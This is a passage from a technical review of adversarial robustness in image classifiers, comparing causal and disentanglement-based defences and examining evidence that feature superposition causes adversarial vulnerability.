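| ResNet-18 | CausalAdv-T | 81.2% | 53.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the style term raised accuracy under attack by similar amounts, from 24.0% to 25.4% and from 24.1% to 25.7%.

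These gains are smaller than the gain from stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right time. In the CausalAdv experiments, ordinary adversarial training had 51.9% accuracy under one attack at its best checkpoint, but 46.4% at the end of training. CausalAdv-M's accuracy fell less, from 54.4% to 51.8%. Part of its benefit therefore seems to come from limiting overfitting to the attacks used in training, which many kinds of additional loss might do.

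### Attacks designed for the defence

Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, so a defence that makes this gradient uninformative can look strong while the classifier remains vulnerable. In both papers, attacks computed on another network did less damage than attacks computed on the defended network itself. This is reassuring, because the attacks from the other network would probably do more damage if the defended network's gradient were uninformative.

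Yang and colleagues tested DRRDN with copied attacks and three standard attacks, two of which used up to 100 steps. They didn't design an attack for DRRDN or use AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, so the robust accuracy they report may be too high.

Zhang and colleagues tested CausalAdv against both a purpose-built attack and a longer version of the standard one. The purpose-built attack, which added the method's own training loss to the attacker's objective, lowered accuracy only from 51.8% to 51.7%. Running the standard attack for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered it to 48.1%. Because the purpose-built attack was weaker than the longer standard one, its result is little evidence of how well CausalAdv would withstand a determined attacker.

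The AutoAttack results are more convincing. With a larger network, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 51.6% when the style term was added to ordinary adversarial training, and from 52.5% to 54.1% when it was added to TRADES. The gain is therefore probably real, though its causal explanation remains uncertain. *CausAdv* (2024), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, also criticises causal defences for relying on tests with CIFAR images and omitting larger datasets such as ImageNet.

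### Twelve models and a correlation of 0.820

If separating the two signals protects classifiers, those that separate them better should be more robust. Ness, Marijan and Bose (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Models*, tested this with four causal classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Besides CausalAdv, they used CAMA, a VAE-based model that encodes changes to an image separately from its other factors, and CaaM, which uses an attention mask to select causal features and the mask's complement to select the rest. The fourth, DICE, builds examples of non-causal content by blanking out the pixels that most affect another classifier's loss. Many causal classifiers approximate the formula

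P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s)·P(s),

which averages predictions over the non-causal signal s. For example, if a blurred animal looks 90% likely to be a camel with sand behind it and 10% likely with grass, and both backgrounds are equally common, the average is 50% whatever the actual background.

Ness and colleagues measured separation as 1 minus the distance correlation between the causal and non-causal signals, so a score of 1 means the two signals are independent. They then ran seven attacks, all variants of three standard methods. Across the 12 trained models, higher separation went with a smaller drop in accuracy (correlation 0.820, p = 0.001).

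| Model | Adversarial training | Separation | Clean images | Average under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | no | 0.93 | 35.1% | 23.3% | 11.8 points |
| CausalAdv | yes | 0.85 | 80.5% | 45.4% | 35.1 points |
| DICE | yes | 0.33 | 79.3% | 39.7% | 39.6 points |
| CaaM | no | 0.06 | 83.6% | 4.5% | 79.1 points |

CAMA has the smallest drop partly because its clean accuracy is low. A classifier that gave every input the same label would have a drop of zero. When Ness and colleagues used accuracy under attack instead of the drop, the correlation with separation was only 0.429 and no longer statistically significant. The correlation was 0.720 when they used the drop relative to clean accuracy, but the classifier that gives every input the same label would also have a relative drop of zero.

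CaaM also has a large influence on the correlation. It was designed to recognise objects in unusual settings, not to resist attacks, and it had the lowest average separation and the largest drops. Without its three results, the correlation for the absolute drop falls to about 0.48, which could be due to chance with only nine points. The 12 points are also not independent, because they come from four designs tested three times each, so the reported p-value overstates the evidence.

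CausalAdv and DICE offer a fairer comparison because both used adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, their separation scores were 0.90 and 0.20, but their accuracy under attack was similar, at 23.7% and 22.3%. The methods differ in other ways, but this result gives little sign that separation matters much once a model has adversarial training. During one stage of DICE's training on CIFAR-100, its separation rose while its accuracy under attack fell.

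A model can easily score well on separation without separating anything useful. If the non-causal signal were random noise, for example, it would be independent of the causal signal and the score would be perfect. A better experiment would train several versions of one model with the same attacks, vary the pressure to separate the signals, and test every version with AutoAttack and purpose-built attacks.

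### Using known factors to make harder training images

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, put the separation in an image generator instead of the classifier. Their method, AdvMix, divides the generator's code into z₁, which can affect the label, and z₂, which can't. The classifier, h, then learns from the worst choice of z₂:

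minimise E[ max over z₂ of loss( h(g(z₁, z₂)), y ) ].

AdvMix trains a classifier on images altered with StyleGAN, a generator whose coarse settings control features such as the pose of a face and whose fine settings mostly control colours. For each training photograph, AdvMix finds settings that reproduce it. It keeps the coarse settings and changes the fine ones by gradient ascent to make the classifier fail, then trains the classifier on the resulting image with the original label. The changes can be large, but they should look realistic.

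On photographs of celebrities, AdvMix raised the accuracy of a smile detector from 90.2% to 92.3%, while choosing fine settings at random gave 90.4%. AdvMix also had the highest accuracy on the other three attributes tested. Ordinary adversarial training with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel lowered accuracy on all four attributes.

AdvMix's search for difficult images helps most when the generator rarely produces them. In one test with coloured digits, 99.9% of the generator's training digits were red. A linear classifier trained with AdvMix reached 85.0% accuracy on digits in mixed colours, compared with 53.6% for one trained with random settings. When all colours were equally common, random settings gave higher accuracy than AdvMix (88.6% compared with 85.1%).

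All these figures are for unattacked test images, so they don't show resistance to small pixel changes. They fit the finding by Stutz and colleagues that training on attacks along the data manifold improves ordinary accuracy. AdvMix teaches a classifier to ignore features such as colour, which may be non-causal but hard to reverse with a small attack. The method depends on someone knowing which factors are irrelevant. Treating the fine settings as irrelevant is reasonable for detecting smiles but would be a poor choice for recognising hair colour.

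### Attacks that exploit no predictive feature

*Ignition Phase* (2025) presents over-reliance on non-robust features as the main cause of adversarial vulnerability from a feature-learning perspective. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights without adding or removing any feature of the data.

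The encoder (x₁ + 100·x₃, x₂) from the discussion of VAEs has a bug of this kind, because x₃ is zero in all real data and so can't predict any label. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks exist and cite examples by Nakkiran. A network trained on those examples can't learn to classify ordinary images.

Sorting predictive features into causal and non-causal ones does not by itself identify x₃. Adversarial training can identify it, because attacks that change x₃ raise the loss. This may be partly why DRRDN and CausalAdv still need adversarial images, even though their stated aim is to separate features.

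## Overlapping features as a cause of adversarial examples

Robust and non-robust features are properties of the data, but adversarial examples may also arise from the way a network stores its features. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles, so a change in one feature also alters the network's readings of others. Researchers call this kind of storage superposition, and they call the unwanted changes interference.

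In small artificial networks, superposition makes attacks easier, and the angles between features predict which attacks will work. The evidence that superposition is a main cause of adversarial examples in ordinary image classifiers is much weaker.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a small network that compresses M features into N hidden units, with N smaller than M, and then tries to recover them:

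h = W·a, a′ = ReLU(Wᵀ·h + b).

Here the vector a lists the values of the features, and column vᵢ of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs.

A network can store two features in one hidden unit by giving them opposite directions, so that h = a₁ − a₂, and read them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct when only one feature is active, but if both features equal 0.8, h is 0 and the network loses both. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, however, they are active together on only one input in 10,000. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a linear readout would leave at least half of each feature's variance unexplained in this case, so the arrangement depends on the ReLU.

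With many features, h is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. If every direction has length 1, the reading of feature j along its own direction is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is the interference. Each term is the value of another feature multiplied by its overlap with feature j, which is the cosine of the angle between their directions. On ordinary inputs most of the aᵢ are zero, so the interference stays small, and a negative bias b can cancel small positive amounts. But an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in ordinary data.

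### Fifty small overlaps

Suppose a feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. If an attacker can move every feature by up to δ, the best attack raises all 51 together, and the reading changes by

δ + 50 · 0.1 · δ = 6δ.

If all the features were at right angles, it would change by only δ. Random changes do much less harm because their effects mostly cancel. If each of the other 50 features moves up or down by δ at random, the typical interference is about 0.7δ.

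The bias offers little protection. Let b be −0.3, and suppose the target feature is absent. If two of the others are active with a value of 1, they cause interference of 0.2, which the bias removes. But if an attacker raises all 50 by 0.1, the interference is 0.5, and the network outputs 0.2 for the absent feature.

The attacker gains much less if the limit applies to the total Euclidean length of the change. The best attack then divides its budget in proportion to the overlaps, and the reading changes by

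√(1² + 50 · 0.1²) · δ = √1.5 · δ ≈ 1.22δ.

More generally, for M unit directions in N dimensions, the average of this gain squared over the features is at least M/N. A layer with five features per dimension therefore has a typical gain of at least √5, or about 2.2. So superposition always gives an attacker some advantage against a linear readout, but that advantage can be modest under a Euclidean limit.

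Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed in Elhage and colleagues' toy models. The attacks could move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most a tenth of the average input norm.

In the toy model, an attacker changes the features directly, but an attacker on a real image model can only change pixels, so the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers also limits how much the features can change.

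### The best attack on a linear network

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on a task where they could always compute the right answer. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for each of k classes, and the class with the largest total is the right one. The network compresses the input x into m dimensions with a linear map E, then computes a score w_c·Ex for each class c. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the right answer.

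Suppose the attacker wants the network to answer t instead of s. A change δ in the input raises the score of t relative to that of s by

(w_t − w_s)·Eδ = δ·Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The best δ of a given Euclidean length therefore points in the direction Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the trained networks, E stored the evidence for each class i in nearly the same direction as wᵢ, so the best δ changes the evidence for class i in proportion to wᵢ·(w_t − w_s), even if i is neither s nor t.

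In an example with three classes in two dimensions, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (0.71, −0.71), and E stores the evidence in the same directions. The table shows what happens when an attacker adds a little evidence for class 3.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Score before | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| Evidence after | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score after | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

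The network switches from class 2 to class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. If class 3 had its own dimension, the added evidence would have changed only the score for class 3.

Gradient-based attacks closely matched the predicted direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. But this is weak evidence about superposition, because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without overlapping features, and a gradient-based attack on such a network should follow nearly the same direction.

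In one control, the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. The network learned to put the classes at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table shows accuracy under attacks of length 0.2 for different numbers of classes per dimension.

| Hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
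| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension are below 100% probably because they include ordinary errors and attacks that changed the right answer.

The number of classes can't explain the whole decline in accuracy, because accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. More classes could still make a network easier to attack even without superposition, since the two leading classes are then likely to be closer together.

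In a further test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged, as the theory predicts.

### Rotations and attacks that transfer

Superposition could also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Suppose we rotate a network's hidden layer by a matrix Q, so that E becomes QE and each w becomes Qw. The best attack is then

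(QE)ᵀ·Q(w_t − w_s) = Eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

the same as before, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Two networks with the same angles between their features therefore have the same best attacks, even if none of their individual hidden units match.

This result also implies that a network can avoid interference from superposition without giving each feature its own coordinate, as long as the features are at right angles. Uselis and colleagues had already linked this geometry to generalisation to new combinations of features. If disentanglement improves robustness by reducing interference, it does so through the angles between features.

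Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the training data to change the angles. They expected networks to arrange features that are often active together so that these features interfere as little as possible. Strong correlations would then leave fewer possible arrangements. In one condition the features were independent, in another they came in pairs, and in a third the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together.

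| Training data | Similarity of angles between runs | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity scores are correlations for networks with six classes in two dimensions. The results fit the theory well, but the training data changed along with the angles. A more direct test would be to train many networks on the same data and check whether attacks transfer better between those that happen to have similar angles.

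### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

For images, the researchers trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the classifier. For each successful attack, they compared a profile of how strongly the pixel change pushes each class's score with a profile of how much each class overlaps with the direction w_t − w_s in the last layer. They left out the source and target classes because the aim of the attack determines their place in both profiles.

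The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between classes. The corrupted images have blur, noise or weather effects, and the attacks can change each pixel by at most 2/255.

| Dimensions | Overlap | Correlation of profiles | Clean images | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
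| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

When the layer is narrow, the overlaps between features predict which other classes an attack will affect. On CIFAR-100, this correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. A ResNet-50 showed the same trend on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy stayed above 94% at every width, so poor accuracy in the narrow transformers doesn't explain the trend.

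Part of the correlation follows from the geometry of the last layer. Each class score is a linear function of that layer's activity, so any attack that shifts the activity roughly towards w_t − w_s must also raise the scores of classes whose weight vectors overlap with that direction. In two dimensions, an attack can shift the activity in few other directions.

The last column raises a larger problem, because widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap by about 80% but raised adversarial accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues point out that adversarial accuracy, unlike accuracy on corrupted images, doesn't follow clean accuracy, and conclude that a general loss of capacity doesn't cause the vulnerability. That is reasonable, but the same figures suggest that overlap in the last layer isn't the main reason these attacks succeed. Overlap influences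 which classes an attack affects, but the vulnerability itself could come from earlier layers, whether or not they have superposition.

Networks can also develop superposition without a narrow layer. In transformers whose last layer had 384 dimensions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance from 29 to 6. The correlation between the profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

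The paper claims that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The synthetic task supports this claim, at least for linear networks with strong overlap. Superposition isn't necessary, because an attacker can exploit x₃ in the encoder (x₁ + 100·x₃, x₂) from the discussion of VAEs, even though the two factors are at right angles.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

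In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, although they accept that their experiments don't prove it.

They trained toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and controlled superposition through sparsity. When features are active on fewer inputs, the network can store more of them. To measure superposition, they summed the squared weights in W and divided by the number of hidden units. Each stored feature's vector has a length of about 1, so this gives the approximate number of features per dimension.

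Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks like those used by Elhage and colleagues. Varying sparsity also changes the inputs, so the models received different data. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the relationship, because fewer active features leave an attacker fewer active ReLUs to exploit.

Vulnerability dropped when the features formed opposite pairs. The paper doesn't explain this, but the example with one hidden unit suggests a reason. Activating one feature in a pair makes the reading of the other negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the attacker can't make an absent feature appear this way.

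Next, they intervened on robustness by training new models at each level of sparsity on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. These models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models the paper examines most closely, the average overlap was about twice as high without adversarial training. This comparison keeps the distribution of the clean data fixed, which was not possible in the first experiment.

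The adversarially trained models were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are more robust than others, which would fit the dip at opposite pairs. Adversarial training might also protect a model in ways unrelated to superposition.

Nobody knows the full set of features in a real network, so the researchers could not control superposition directly. Instead, they compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different strengths of adversarial training. They trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct each network's activations from a few learned features. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations with less error, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition.

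They could think of no other explanation for the lower errors, but adversarial training might make a layer's activity vary in fewer directions. A few features would then describe that activity better even if the overlaps stayed the same. This is plausible because adversarial training makes classifiers rely less on non-robust features. The ResNet18 experiment also can't show whether reducing superposition would make the network more robust, because it changes robustness and measures a proxy for superposition.

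In a further test, attacked images activated more of the autoencoders' features. In the last stage of the network, the average number rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack, as we would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But an autoencoder may also need more features simply because attacked images produce unfamiliar activity.

### More features after adversarial training

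*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training sometimes increases superposition. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of the total activity in the autoencoder, added up over many inputs. The effective number of features is

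F = exp( −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ ),

and the measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons in the layer. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activity and the others for 10% each, F is only 2.6. On toy models in which the researchers could also measure superposition from the weights, the two measures had a correlation of 0.94.

They then applied adversarial training of several strengths to small networks and versions of ResNet-18, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The effective number of features rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. The change also depended on width, as networks with a single hidden layer lost features if they had eight units and gained them if they had 512, even on tasks with ten classes.

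In a ResNet-18 of normal width, early layers lost up to half their effective features while later ones gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the normal width, the gain in the later layers disappeared.

According to Bereska and colleagues, adversarial training adds features that help a network resist attacks if the network has capacity to spare. When capacity is scarce, it removes features, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. They acknowledge that some of their results don't fit this account. For example, moderate adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while stronger training reduced it below the starting point.

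### Whether the results conflict

If F is a good measure of superposition, the results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces it. They don't contradict the claim that overlapping features can make a network vulnerable, because F doesn't measure overlap. For example, if the shares of four features change from 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% to 25% each, F rises from 2.6 to 4 even if every feature keeps the same direction.

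More features don't necessarily mean more interference. A layer with 500 neurons can go from 100 to 200 features with all of them still at right angles. Bereska and colleagues report many of their results as ratios to the feature count before adversarial training, and a doubling means something different for a layer with room to spare than for one that is already full.

The measures used in these studies differ as follows.

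| Study | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stevinson and colleagues | angles between known classes | covers only the last layer |
| Gorton and Lewis, toy models | features per dimension, from the weights | requires known features |
| Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18 | error of a sparse autoencoder | also depends on how varied the activity is |
| Bereska and colleagues | how evenly activity is spread over features | ignores angles |

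The two sets of experiments also differ in their networks' spare capacity. Gorton and Lewis's toy models had to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, and their ResNet18 had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Bereska and colleagues saw the largest increases with few classes or wide networks. By their account, adversarial training should have reduced the number of features in Gorton and Lewis's networks, so the two studies may agree more than their conclusions suggest. Researchers could check this by applying both autoencoder measures to the same networks.

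Both measures also depend on whether sparse autoencoders find the features that a network uses, which is doubtful. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests, even though their feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Wider dictionaries can also split one feature into several. Bereska and colleagues found that their counts levelled off with a strong enough sparsity penalty, but they still recommend using the counts only to compare networks measured in the same way.

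To settle whether overlapping features cause adversarial examples, researchers would need to reduce overlap in a trained image classifier without changing its size or its accuracy on clean images, and then attack it. The survey found no method that reduces superposition while preserving a network's capabilities. In the clearest control so far, Stevinson and colleagues gave each class its own dimension, which worked because they knew how many features their task required.
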